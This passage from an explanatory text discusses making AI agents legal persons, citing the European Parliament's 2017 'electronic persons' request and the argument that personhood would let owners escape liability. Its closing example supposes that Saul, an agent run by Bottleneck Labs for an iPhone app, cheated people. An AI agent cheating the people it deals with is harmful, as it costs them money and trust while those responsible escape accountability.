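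### Agents as legal persons

A more radical idea is to make the agent itself liable, so that a victim could claim from a fund or an insurance policy in the agent's name without working out which human was at fault. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons", which would have to make good any damage they caused, but the Commission never proposed it.

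Insuring the deployer can achieve much the same result as making the agent a legal person, and personhood would give owners a way to escape responsibility. *Of, for, and by the People* (Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, 2017) warns that people could use an artificial person to shield themselves from liability. Companies can also shield their owners to some extent, but a court can question and punish a company's directors. If Saul, the agent that Bottleneck Labs put in charge of an iPhone app, had been a legal person, anyone it cheated could have sued it for the $250 in its bank account, and Bottleneck Labs could have started again the next day with another agent.
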